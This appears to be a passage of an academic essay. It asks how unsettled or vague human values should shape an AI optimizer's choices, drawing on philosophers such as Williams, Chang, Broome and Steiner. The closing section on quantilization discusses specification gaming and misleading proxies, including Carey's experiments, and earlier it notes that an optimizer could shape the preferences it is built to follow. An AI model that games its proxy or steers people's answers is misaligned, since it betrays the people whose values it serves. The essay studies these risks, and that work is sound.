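Thoma takes the renter's desires as given and asks whether they determine a ranking. Charlie Steiner, in the essays that end with *Goodhart: Endgame*, starts with how to infer a person's values at all. A person is a physical system, and inferring values from a physical system requires first choosing a model of it. The inferred values depend on what the modeler counts as part of the person, what they do when the person says different things at different times, and how they extend the person's preferences to new situations.

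Steiner argues that when several of these models fit all the facts about a person, no single one is the true account, so it would be a mistake to assign each a probability of being right. In that case there are no "True Values" for an optimizer to miss. Goodhart's law then describes how several sets of inferred values diverge under strong optimization. Steiner thinks the usual version of the law still works when people are simply wrong about what a proxy will lead to.

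A commenter on the series objected that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer, since none of his modeling decisions rules out a correct answer. The objection is right about those decisions. A surveyor also has to choose instruments and a method, and the mountain still has a height. Showing that a value is missing takes several models that fit everything true of a person equally well and still give different answers. Thoma's renter and Armstrong's person, who had no settled view on population, are examples for particular questions, but they don't show that this holds for all values. On Steiner's own account, the models give the same answers about much of ordinary life.

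The commenter added that Goodhart's law is a warning about the best case, in which true values exist and an optimizer still misses them. Without true values, the commenter argued, the difficulty is worse, or at least different. Steiner replied that he was criticizing the habit of judging an AI by comparing its results with a person's real utility function. He left open how to define misalignment without that standard.

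### Hidden boundaries

Epistemicists, most famously the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, though nobody can know that number. On their view, your words to Mary likewise either were a promise or were not, and exactly one weighting of art against homelessness is correct.

This view has the advantage of keeping ordinary logic intact. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then removing all of them one at a time never does either, which is absurd. Epistemicists reply that one particular grain does make the difference. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, considers this the most conservative way out of the paradox. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argued that the view's defenders need to give a reason to believe that the hidden boundaries exist and explain why nobody can find them.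 He thought that doing both well would make the theory very competitive, given the weaknesses of its rivals.

Williamson explains our ignorance by how words get their meaning. The exact boundary of "blue" depends on how a whole community uses the word, and it would move if distant speakers used the word slightly differently. Someone who picks patch 545 in a long series as the last blue one may be right. But the guess would have been wrong if a few strangers had talked differently, so it is not knowledge.

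Williams argues that this explanation fails for moral words. On an imaginary planet much like Earth, people's use of "permissible" follows Kant's moral law, while on Earth it follows the consequences of actions. Visitors from Earth would think the inhabitants disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. The meaning of "permissible" therefore doesn't shift with usage in the way Williamson's explanation of our ignorance requires, though a hidden boundary might still exist for some other reason.

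Watson holds that every borderline case has a true answer but that there is no sharp boundary. On this view, the cases where a word applies are scattered irregularly through the gray zone, as one would expect if meaning follows people's uneven usage. A man could count as bald while another with slightly less hair did not. Learning the answer to one case would therefore not let someone safely infer the answer to the next.

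If epistemicism is true, complete information would include the hidden answers about borderline cases and remove the doubt. But no data that people could collect would reveal those answers, so in practice this kind of caution would last just as long. Epistemicism would still change how to act in the meantime, because an epistemicist can treat a borderline verdict as an unknown fact and assign it a probability.

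Even people who reject epistemicism have reason not to call a question unanswerable too quickly. For example, a snake's tail begins where its ribs end, although "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question with no answer.

### A fourth relation?

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Neither choice seems better, and they don't seem equally good. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, the philosopher Ruth Chang summarizes her argument that such cases don't arise from ignorance about whether one option is better or the two are equal. She concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Options on a par are incomparable in the sense defined earlier, but Chang insists that people can still compare them.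 If she is right, the settled verdict in the student's case is that his options are on a par. An optimizer that gives each outcome a single number could not express that verdict, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, holds that "better than" is vague, like "redder than". We can compare a reddish orange with a range of colors from bluish purple to pure red. The purples are not redder than the orange, the reds are, and the colors in between are borderline. As the borderline colors get closer to red, the case for calling them redder than the orange grows steadily stronger. If they all stood in one fixed relation to the orange, as Chang's view would suggest, the case would not get stronger across that range. Similarly, a safer route to Britain should strengthen the case for leaving even when the choice remains doubtful.

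In Broome's main argument, the student chooses twice. On the first day he can take a fairly safe route, and he stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he leaves. This outcome is definitely worse than leaving by the safer route would have been. On Broome's view, one of the two choices is wrong on every way of making "better than" exact, so the student certainly made a mistake, though there may be no answer to which choice it was. But if staying was on a par with both routes, he may have done nothing wrong. Chang accepts this and thinks that the freedom to change direction at some cost is part of a rational life.

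Broome once made a stronger argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. If it is definitely false that X is better than Y but not definitely false that Y is better than X, the principle implies that Y is definitely better. Luke Elson gave a counterexample based on his holiday preferences. He prefers large countries to others and has no further preference about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is borderline. It is definitely false that Ireland is better than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome now accepts that the principle is not true in every case.

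Chang also argues for parity with a "chaining argument", which has met similar criticism. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that it is most likely a version of the heap paradox, and that if it isn't, it either begs the question or persuades nobody who doubts parity.

Chang's other objection to the vagueness view is that the question of which option was better stays open after a hard choice. By contrast, someone who must sort Herbert, a borderline bald man, into a "bald" or "not bald" pile can just choose one, and no question remains. Williams replies that the difference comes from the stakes. He imagines a woman, Alpha, who is about to enter a machine that will scramble her mind and body so much that there is no fact about whether the person who steps out, Omega, is Alpha. Alpha will receive some goods and must decide whether Omega or a stranger called Beta does forced labor in return.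 Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. If Omega is Alpha, Omega should do the labor, because the goods were hers. If not, Alpha should choose Beta, who would suffer less. This is a borderline case like Herbert's, but tossing a coin seems callous, and afterward Alpha could still wonder whether she did right. Chang answers that even trivial comparisons can stay open, such as a teacher's choice of the more beautiful of two very different finger paintings.

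Neither side thinks a hidden fact about the student would show which option is better. They disagree about whether the missing ranking is a gap in the concept of "better" or is itself a verdict.

### Finding a verdict and making one

Reflection sometimes reveals a verdict that was already there. The renter might remember hating every long commute they have had and realize that flat E was never a serious option. That conclusion follows from what was already true of the renter, so anyone with complete information could have predicted it.

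In other cases reflection adds something new. Thoma describes two ways the renter could become consistent. The renter could refine the underlying desires, so that size now matters more to them than commuting, or pick a ranking arbitrarily and stick to it while the desires stay as vague as before. Refining the desires makes the renter's interests precise, but after an arbitrary pick one can still argue that the renter's welfare is unsettled.

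Chang thinks people play a larger part in creating value. As Broome describes her view, the student can create a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother. Broome objects that people must weigh such commitments against their other values, which may lead to another hard choice. He adds that people often decide without committing themselves to anything. Williams thinks choosing in an unsettled case amounts to making a judgment call without grounds, which then limits later choices. For example, if Alpha accepts goods on the basis that she and Omega are the same person, she cannot consistently treat Omega as a stranger in the next deal.

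People can easily mistake a verdict they have made for one they have found. Suppose someone asks whether cutting off one head of a two-headed man decapitates him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker could appear to answer by stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head". That stipulation only changes the subject, but listeners might think the speaker was applying something already known about decapitation. Reflection can mislead in the same way. If Armstrong's person had gone through only one of the hundred simulated courses, they might have become convinced of the total view and believed they had discovered it. A verdict counts as found if other reasonable ways of reflecting would have led to it too.

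Reflection can therefore settle an unsettled verdict, but it does so by changing the person. Thoma notes that decision researchers often think people construct preferences on the spot when they have to choose. If so, data on preferences can include answers that the questions produced rather than uncovered, and different wording might have produced different answers. An optimizer that controls which questions people face, or in what setting, would influence the verdicts it was built to follow.

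Someone also has to decide how to fill the remaining gaps. Thoma thinks policymakers who do this for other people should do it openly and under democratic control. Steiner wants an AI to model people the way they want to be modeled. The AI would already need some model of people to find out what they want, and Steiner accepts this circularity.

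## Should unsettled verdicts change how an agent chooses?

People often have to act while a question is still unsettled. Suppose the party election is today, and you must vote for Mary or Fred. If you have forgotten whether you promised Mary your vote, you can estimate how likely it is that you did, and weigh the risk of breaking a promise against Fred's better policies. If you remember every word and it was a borderline promise, there is nothing left to estimate. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams identifies three kinds of answer to what you should do in that second case. You could treat the borderline promise as ordinary uncertainty, revise the rules of logic, or make up your mind and stay bound by the choice.

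### The small-improvement test

Unsettled verdicts and ordinary uncertainty can lead to different behavior when an option gets slightly better. Suppose two readings score options A and B like this.

| Option | Reading one | Reading two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| A, improved by 1 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

If one of the two readings is correct and they are equally likely, an agent should compare the averages. B averages 7.5 and A averages 7, so the agent should choose B, but improving A by 1 would reverse the choice. If the verdict is unsettled, neither reading is correct and the averages don't estimate anything. A is better than B on reading one and worse on reading two, and improving A by 1 doesn't change that. A would have to improve by more than 5 to be better on both.

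Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a choice between saving your mother from a flood and saving your father from an avalanche. You can save only one, and you have no preference between them. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counseling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. If the two options had been exactly equal, the counseling would break the tie and you would have to save your father, but most people would still be torn. By contrast, Williams describes a donor who can give to a charity with either of two credit cards. If one card company adds 0.5% to the gift, the donor should obviously use that card.

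*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies the same test to AI agents. If an agent prefers an improved A to A, but doesn't prefer the improved A to B, then A and B are not equal for that agent. An optimizer that ranks options by a single score can't behave like this, because any improvement breaks a tie.

The test can't distinguish an unsettled verdict from some kinds of uncertainty. An agent may believe that one of the readings is correct without having an exact probability for each. Suppose the agent can only put the chance of reading one between 40% and 60%. B has the higher average if the chance is below about 56%, and A if it is above. After the improvement, this threshold falls to about 44%. Both thresholds lie inside the agent's range, so the agent is undecided before and after the improvement, just as if the verdict were unsettled.

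### Treating it as ordinary uncertainty

Epistemicists believe vague words have hidden boundaries, so they can treat an unsettled verdict as ordinary uncertainty, which existing decision theory already covers. But they still have to say whether the uncertainty is about facts or about values. In an example from Williams, an outcome is worth 1 if a vague word applies to it and 0 if it doesn't, and the outcome is a borderline case. The alternative is worth 0.8. If you are uncertain about a fact and think both possibilities equally likely, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so you should take the 0.8. If you are uncertain about which values are correct, Williams thinks you should leave that doubt out of the calculation. The outcome's expected value is then either 1 or 0, and you can't tell which, so you don't know whether to take the 0.8. Williams leans toward treating the uncertainty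 as factual, but knows of no compelling argument on either side.

The main objection to treating the case as uncertainty comes from the small-improvement test. An agent with exact probabilities can be torn between the arts charity and the homelessness charity only if their expected values are exactly tied, and then one extra penny for either would decide the matter. But people facing such choices stay torn after the penny is added. Someone who treats the case as uncertainty can reply that the probabilities are inexact, but philosophers disagree about how an agent with inexact probabilities should choose. On the philosopher Susanna Rinard's proposal, it would be indeterminate what the agent should do, so the original problem would return.

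Since Williams doubts that epistemicism works for moral words, he thinks the most promising version of this answer is one that the philosophers Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron developed for statements about the future. On their view, the world itself leaves open whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but it still makes sense to be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. The comparison is limited, because people can wait and see whether the trains run, but nothing will ever happen that turns a borderline promise into a clear one.

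### Revising the logic

Williams illustrates this family with a bower bird, for which the value of an outcome is the number of blue objects in it. Pecking right gets the bird one more blue object, and pecking left gets it two borderline blue objects. In ordinary logic, pecking left adds either 2 or 0 to the value, and nothing settles which.

Suppose the rule instead has the bird count objects of which it is *true* that they are blue. In ordinary logic this makes no difference. But some philosophers think borderline statements are neither true nor false, some think they are both, and others think they are true to some degree. On these theories the reworded rule gives a definite answer, though the answer depends on the theory.

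| Theory of borderline statements | Value added by pecking left | Value added by pecking right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Both true and false | 2 | 1 | Left |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | Left |
| True to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | Right |

So a rule can contain a vague word without making the choice vague. But rewording does little to settle the choice between the two charities, because the difficulty is in weighing one good against another. In that case, the statement "you should give to the arts charity" is itself borderline.

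Williams argues that people who think borderline statements are neither true nor false, and people who think they are both, should give the same advice in such cases, namely that either option is permissible. He objects that this allows too much. Suppose you have promised the bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You should surely bring the spoon, but on these theories the fork seems just as acceptable.

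Degrees of truth avoid this problem. A rule of choosing the option that is permissible to the highest degree selects the spoon. Williams considers this the best theory in the family. One way to measure the degree is by the share of readings on which a statement is true. In the charity example, the arts donation scores higher on only 22% of the range of acceptable weights, so the rule selects the homelessness charity. But this depends on counting all the weights in the range equally, which is itself a choice. If the readings split exactly in half, a tiny improvement would also decide the choice, as it does for an agent with exact probabilities.

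The rule also ignores how much is at stake. Williams points out that a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty, choosing the option most likely to be permissible, is known to fail. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has one drug that will partly relieve a patient's condition. The doctor also has two other drugs, one that would cure the patient and one that would kill, but can't tell which is which. The first drug is certainly not the best of the three, so the rule rejects it, but the doctor should obviously prescribe it.

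### Making up one's mind

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, developed his own answer with another version of the story in which Alpha enters a scrambling machine and Omega steps out. In this version, Alpha cares only about herself. A broker offers her an investment that would make Omega rich, but she would have to give up a last party to pay for it. Williams assigns these values to the outcomes.

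| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that the machine simply has a 50% chance of replacing Alpha with someone else. Investing has an expected value of 0 and refusing has an expected value of −40, so she should invest. The +100 comes entirely from the riches, and an uncertain Alpha has a tipping point at which she should switch to refusing, which is when the riches are worth less than 20.

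In the original story, Alpha can't average the columns. If Omega is Alpha, investing is better whenever the riches are worth more than 10, but if Omega is someone else, refusing is better by 10 however large the riches are. Williams defends a model on which Alpha may do either. If someone could wipe her memory and repeat the offer many times, she would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse. He argues that always refusing would amount to treating Omega as someone else, and always investing to treating Omega as Alpha.

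The general rule is that a choice is permissible unless it is definitely wrong, meaning wrong on every reading. *Indeterminate Oughts* defends this rule with an argument about blame. If you vote for Mary, people can criticize you only by taking a side on whether you had promised, and they have no better grounds for their side than you have for yours.

Suppose an agent passes up the improved A for B, which is fine on reading two, and later swaps B for the original A, which is fine on reading one. Like Sartre's student, who stayed and then left by the more dangerous route, it ends up with something definitely worse than it could have had. No single reading allows both choices, so the sequence is impermissible on Williams's rule. Choosing B therefore commits the agent to reading two when similar questions come up.

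Binding can leave some questions open. If you give to the arts charity, you commit yourself to a weight of at least 0.56 for the arts. Suppose that next year the arts donation would do only 18 units of good, while the other would still do 25. The arts donation is then better only if the arts have a weight above 0.58. Your commitment allows weights above and below 0.58, so it doesn't settle which donation is better.

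An agent could stay consistent by keeping a record of its choices, without forming any opinion about the promise. Williams prefers the view that the agent does make a judgment, because from then on it acts exactly like someone who believes the promise was (or wasn't) made. Either way, an AI system running as many copies would need to coordinate them, since two copies that resolved the same question differently could together make the losing pair of trades.

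The main objection is that the choice is arbitrary. Suppose you decide that your words were a promise, and a friend in the same position decides that the same words were not. Each of you must think the other voted wrongly. But you both used the same method to decide, so each of you must also admit that it is unreliable. Williams accepts this and says it explains the "angst" that people feel about hard choices. He compares the process to an unreliable coffee machine, which can still make a great cup of coffee.

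This reply is convincing for small decisions. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* gives the example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, where picking arbitrarily seems entirely appropriate. The reply is less convincing when an AI system settles a question that affects millions of people, because they would have to live with a judgment they never made.

### Two boxes and a coin

Real choices usually involve both unsettled verdicts and uncertainty about what will happen. Hare (2010) introduced in *Take the sugar* a puzzle that combines them, now known as opaque sweetening. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* gives a version with vacations. You have no preference between a ski vacation and a beach vacation, and adding $20 to either wouldn't give you one. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes into a large box and which into a regular box, then adds $20 to the large box. You can't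 see inside either box. The puzzle is whether you must take the large box.

Use the earlier scores, with skiing as A, the beach as B, and the $20 worth 1 on both readings.

| Box | Heads | Tails | Average on reading one | Average on reading two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Ski + $20 | Beach + $20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Regular | Beach | Ski | 8 | 6.5 |

On both readings the large box has the higher average. But if you knew the coin had landed heads, you would be choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and you have no preference between those. The same is true for tails. So you know in advance that you won't prefer what is in the large box to what is in the regular one.

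Hare leaned toward a theory he called prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one reading. The regular box fails this test, so prospectism requires taking the large one. Williams agrees with the verdict and notes that his own theory conflicts with the view that hard choices stay hard under this kind of sweetening.

Bales and colleagues disagree. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which is related to the rule that one should never choose an option that does worse whatever happens. Competitiveness says that an option is permissible if, in every possible outcome, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes meet this condition. They also point out that prospectism's verdict depends on the coin being fair. Suppose the ski voucher goes into the large box only if a die lands on six. The large box then probably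 holds the beach vacation, which is better on reading two, and the regular box probably holds the ski vacation, which is better on reading one. Prospectism now permits either box, although the large one still has an extra $20. Bales and colleagues find it odd that the case for taking the extra money should disappear when the odds change.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for choosing the large box. One argument for allowing either box is that you may defer to your better-informed future self, who won't prefer the large one. They reply with an example in which you choose between two bets on a coin toss, one that wins a prize on heads and one that wins the same prize on tails. You know that you will prefer one bet once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. Your present attitudes therefore don't always have to match those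 you know you will have later.

Their main argument is that you should be indifferent between "ski on heads, beach on tails" and "beach on heads, ski on tails". If so, you must take the large box, because it holds the first gamble plus $20 and the regular box holds the second. To show that you should be indifferent, they add an outcome that is worse than both vacations in every way, such as eating poison. It shouldn't matter whether you ski on heads and eat poison on tails or the other way around, and the same is true of the beach and poison. They then consider three equally likely states that lead to skiing, the beach and poison, in that order. If you swap poison with skiing, then with the beach, then with skiing again, poison ends up back where it started and the two vacations have changed places. If you were indifferent to each swap, you should be indifferent to the overall change.

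The argument assumes that indifference carries along a chain of swaps, and that you may ignore any state in which two gambles give the same result. A closely related assumption is the standard Independence axiom, on which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is preferable. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the philosopher Harvey Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, Independence conflicts with the principle that you shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless you prefer at least one of its possible results to at least one of the other's. He takes this as a reason to look for a decision theory without Independence.

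Francis and Gustafsson instead reject Lederman's principle, with a job-offer example. You can take either a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package is better on both salary and vacation. But you may not prefer the fixed package to either of the other two. Suppose one reading values a day of vacation at $1,000 and another at $4,000. The first ranks the $200,000 package above the fixed one, and the second ranks the $100,000 package above it. Both still rank the fixed package above the coin toss.

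Doody shows that each side has to accept something unattractive. Suppose you can pay $2.50 for the large box or roll a die. If you roll a one, you get the regular box, and otherwise you get the large box for free. Rolling has a five in six chance of giving you the same vacation as paying, plus $2.50. If you roll a one, you get the other vacation, which you don't consider worse. But either way you have an even chance of each vacation, and paying leaves you with $17.50, while rolling gives you $16.67 on average. So on every reading you must pay. Doody thinks people who accept this need to explain why rolling seems at least permissible, and that their opponents should give up the transitivity of preference, which may expose them to losing trades.

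An agent that takes the large box 1,000 times ends up with about 500 ski vacations, about 500 beach vacations and $20,000, while one that takes the regular box each time gets about the same vacations and no money. If the values of the vacations simply add up, no plausible view of skiing and beaches favors the regular box. An AI system makes many choices, so it has a stronger reason than a person choosing once to compare whole gambles on each reading.

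### From unsettledness to caution

None of these rules favors caution as such. Suppose an optimizer can leave the world alone, which scores 0 on both readings, or transform it, which scores +100 on the first and −100 on the second. Williams's rule permits either choice. The conclusion that the optimizer should leave the world alone requires a further premise.

Williams gives an example in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. Alpha will receive some goods in exchange for work, which she can do before she enters the machine or leave for Omega to do afterward. If Omega is Alpha, both arrangements are fine. If not, making Omega work is repugnant. Alpha should clearly do the work herself. Williams concludes that people should avoid options that are only arguably permissible when another is definitely permissible, and he calls this "indeterminacy aversion".

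This premise supports leaving the world alone only if doing so is definitely permissible. If reading one requires an agent to always do what is best, then leaving the world alone is wrong on that reading, because it scores 100 points less than transforming it. Neither option is then definitely permissible, and indeterminacy aversion favors neither. But most people think they may pass up some good they could do, such as saving a stranger by jumping onto a railway track. If that permission also covers the optimizer, leaving the world alone is permissible on every reading and transforming it isn't, so the optimizer should hold back. An optimizer that only maximizes a score has no such permission unless its designers build one in.

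A stricter principle would forbid anything that is wrong on some reading. Williams mentions a similar idea, which extends the view that if an outcome is wrong to cause, it is also wrong to risk. The principle is too strict when no option is safe. When Alpha had to assign forced labor to Omega or to a stranger, each choice was wrong on one reading, so the principle would forbid both.

### Results that are terrible on some reading

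Another premise is that an agent should be especially reluctant to cause something that is terrible on some reading, even if it is wonderful on another. Under ordinary uncertainty, this reluctance is easy to understand, since the terrible possibility might turn out to be real. When a verdict is unsettled, the terrible reading can't turn out to have been the correct one. People might later adopt reading two and be horrified if the world had been transformed, but they might also adopt reading one and regret it if the world had not been.

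The premise therefore needs support from people's own values. Many people think that causing a disaster is worse than failing to create a paradise. If they firmly hold that view about cases like this one, it can settle what the optimizer should do, even though the value of the transformed world remains unsettled. Similarly, a rule that borderline promises don't bind anyone settles whether a person is bound, even when it is unsettled whether they made a promise. If people hold no such view about disasters and paradises, designers who build in the reluctance are adding a value of their own.

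The premise also becomes less useful as the number of readings grows. Bales and colleagues criticize a rule for ordinary uncertainty that tells an agent to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. They call the rule absurdly extreme and add that the worst possible outcome is often the same for every option, in which case the rule permits everything. Something similar can happen with readings. For example, people have not settled how much wild animal suffering matters. On a reading that gives it great weight, the world may already be terrible, so leaving it alone would not avoid a terrible result. A reluctance to cause terrible things could still favor inaction, but only if an agent is less responsible for what it allows than for what it does, which is a separate moral claim.

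### Is there a hidden great good?

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner denies that an "indescribable heavenworld" lies where different models of our preferences disagree. Such a world would seem strange or bad to us however closely we looked, but would really be wonderful, and some people worry that a cautious AI could miss it. Steiner starts from a different premise, that there are no True Values that could make such a world wonderful without our being able to see why. Where the models disagree, he writes, we would find "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down, which is bad".

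Stuart Armstrong's essay *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* gives some support to the denial. Armstrong asked whether a world could violate our values in a way that nobody could summarize. He thought this almost impossible by definition, because our values come from us. A trustworthy AI could at least say which value the world violated and how it had worked out that we held it. If our values are underdefined, the AI could list the plausible versions under which the world would be a hell. The same reasoning suggests that nothing could fulfill our values in a way that nobody could summarize.

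Armstrong's argument guarantees only a summary of the world, which may not be enough for us to judge it ourselves. He also thought that only a small part of what people can understand could be described to them without fundamentally changing their values. Hearing about a very strange world might therefore give us a verdict we didn't have before.

Even if Steiner is right that there is no hidden good, this doesn't establish that an optimizer should be cautious. By Armstrong's reasoning, if there is no hidden heaven beyond the familiar range, there is no hidden hell either. The +100 in the example was never hidden, since someone who holds the total view can explain exactly why a much larger population would be better. Wei Dai's worry about waste applies to goods like this, which count as good on one reading but not on another. Steiner would have to add that such goods count for less than those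 that are good on every reading.

He therefore relies on the other half of his claim, that it is bad when human preferences break down. This is convincing for worlds where people have lost the ability to form or express preferences, for instance because an AI manipulated them. Almost everyone would consider that terrible. But that verdict is settled, so an optimizer should avoid such a world without any special rule for unsettled cases. The claim is much less convincing for the world of 2,000 people with well-being of 8. The people there could have preferences as clear as ours, even though we can't say whether their world is better than one with 1,000 people at 10.

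Steiner gives a better reason for caution in the comments. He wouldn't trust his own evaluations of weird situations, especially ones chosen because they make his evaluations weird. An optimizer that follows one model of his preferences will tend to find such situations, just as one that follows the total view will tend to choose enormous populations. This is a good reason not to let an optimizer pick one reading and pursue it as far as possible, but not a reason to avoid every step outside the familiar range.

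A commenter pointed out that the future is different from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies, so sometimes every option is unfamiliar. Leaving the world alone would then be unfamiliar too, and an optimizer would need some other way to choose.

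## How should an optimizer act on each kind of caution?

Suppose an optimizer can choose among three options. The familiar option is worth 5 on every reading. The noisy option has a settled value that nobody knows exactly. Judges have made n estimates of it, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 6. The estimates average 8, with a standard error of 6/√n. The unsettled option is worth exactly 14 on reading one and exactly 2 on reading two.

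A designer who wants caution might score each option by its mean minus its spread. For N, the spread is the standard error. For U, the two readings average 8 and each is 6 away from that average, so the spread is 6. After one judgment of N, N and U both score 2, so the optimizer takes the familiar option. The table shows the scores as judgments accumulate, assuming N's average stays at 8.

| Judgments | Familiar option | N | U |
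|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 36 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

N beats the familiar option from the fifth judgment on. U never does, because the 14 and the 2 were exact from the start.

### Two opposite mistakes

An optimizer can easily let the penalty on U shrink by mistake as answers accumulate, because those answers can look like noisy data. Suppose people call U a 14 or a 2 depending on how an interviewer phrases the question, and interviewers use both phrasings equally often. The answers then average 8 with a standard deviation of 6, just like the estimates of N, so the standard error is again 6/√n. An optimizer that subtracts the standard error scores U at 6 after nine answers and 7 after 36, and chooses U with growing confidence. More answers give a more precise average, but U is not worth 8 on either reading. The optimizer believes it has almost certainly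 gained 3 points, when it has gained 9 on one reading and lost 3 on the other.

An optimizer makes the opposite mistake, never trusting N, if it subtracts the standard deviation of the individual estimates. That standard deviation stays near 6 however many estimates there are, so N's score stays near 2. But if the errors are normally distributed and the estimates are the only evidence, the chance that N is worth less than the familiar option falls from 31% after one estimate to 7% after nine and 0.1% after 36. By then, the optimizer loses about 3 points each time it passes N up.

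The lower-bound rule, which subtracts a margin that shrinks as data accumulates, is enough for N. It isn't clear that "mean minus spread" is a sensible rule for U, because the mean of the two readings doesn't estimate anything.

### Five rules for an unsettled option

The simplest rule is to average the readings. With equal weights, U scores 8 and the optimizer chooses it, giving up 3 points on reading two. The choice is not very sensitive to the weights, since the optimizer picks U whenever reading one has more than a quarter of the weight.

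An optimizer that scores each option by its worst reading gives U a 2 and stays with the familiar option. On reading one, that choice scores 9 points less than U, and the optimizer would make the same choice even if U scored 14,000 on that reading. A pessimistic designer could instead minimize the largest possible regret, which is the most points an option could fall short of the best one on any reading. The largest regret is 3 for U and 9 for the familiar option, so this designer would choose U.

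*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for decision makers whose evidence fits several theories. The difficulty arises with only two actions and two possible states of the world. In that case, however, one of the states is the actual one.

The economist Truman Bewley studied agents who can't always rank their options. His *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) added an "inertia assumption" that the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for an alternative it prefers. In the version in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (2011), the agent has a set of probability distributions and leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under all of them.

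If we replace distributions with readings, an optimizer keeps whichever option it starts with, because U is worse on reading two and the familiar option is worse on reading one. Designers would therefore have to define the status quo, which could be the present world, its current trend, or whatever would happen with the optimizer switched off. The advantage is that no series of changes can lower the score on any reading. In the earlier example of losing trades, an agent with the improved A would never have swapped it for B.

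Bewley's rule also suits N. In *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, Bewley argued that some standard uses of confidence regions, the ranges of plausible values that statisticians compute from data, are in the spirit of this theory. If the optimizer switches to N once the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5, it switches at the 16th judgment, when the interval starts at 5.06. So under the same rule, the optimizer's caution fades for N but persists for U, as long as it doesn't treat the readings as a range of estimates.

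The rule can also work without a status quo. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) discusses completing a unanimity rule with a worst-case rule, which must agree with the unanimity rule wherever unanimity gives a ranking. With this combination, the optimizer prefers the familiar option to U regardless of its starting point.

A fourth possibility is to stay in the familiar range. The optimizer would then avoid U, because its value differs by 12 points between the two readings. This rule differs from the worst-case rule when an option's value differs between the readings but is good on both. If U were worth 6 points more, it would be worth 20 on reading one and 8 on reading two. It would then beat the familiar option by at least 3 points on either reading, but the optimizer would avoid it because the readings would still be 12 points apart.

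### Sampling from ordinary good options

The fifth rule limits how hard the optimizer searches. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer". A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

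Suppose people facing our choice would pick U once in 1,000 times, the familiar option 99 times, and something worse the other 900 times. If the optimizer ranks actions by their average over the readings, the top 10% of these choices consists of U and the familiar option, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks U 1% of the time. The table compares the five rules, with the familiar option as the status quo.

| Rule | Choice when U is worth 14 and 2 | Choice when U is worth 20 and 8 |
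|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | U | U |
| Worst reading | Familiar option | U |
| Bewley's inertia rule | Familiar option | U |
| Familiar range | Familiar option | Familiar option |
| 0.1-quantilizer | U 1% of the time | U 1% of the time |

A 0.1-quantilizer makes any action at most ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Taylor proved that its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of following the base distribution. This bound holds separately for each reading of what counts as harm, so nobody has to weigh the readings against each other. But the factor of ten compounds over a series of choices, so after ten independent rounds a particular sequence of actions could be ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when actions in the base distribution tend to have very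 high or very low value.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also shows that quantilization's guarantee holds only if the proxy can't underrate an action by more than a fixed amount. The proxy may overrate actions without limit. If it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitating ordinary behavior has a guarantee. This may happen with an unsettled verdict, since one reading can rate an action far higher than the proxy does and another far lower.

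Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach a finish line quickly. Quantilizers got better true results than full optimizers on all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, on a task with a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation, and on the other two quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing is worthwhile only when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, which is a reason to expect mixed results.

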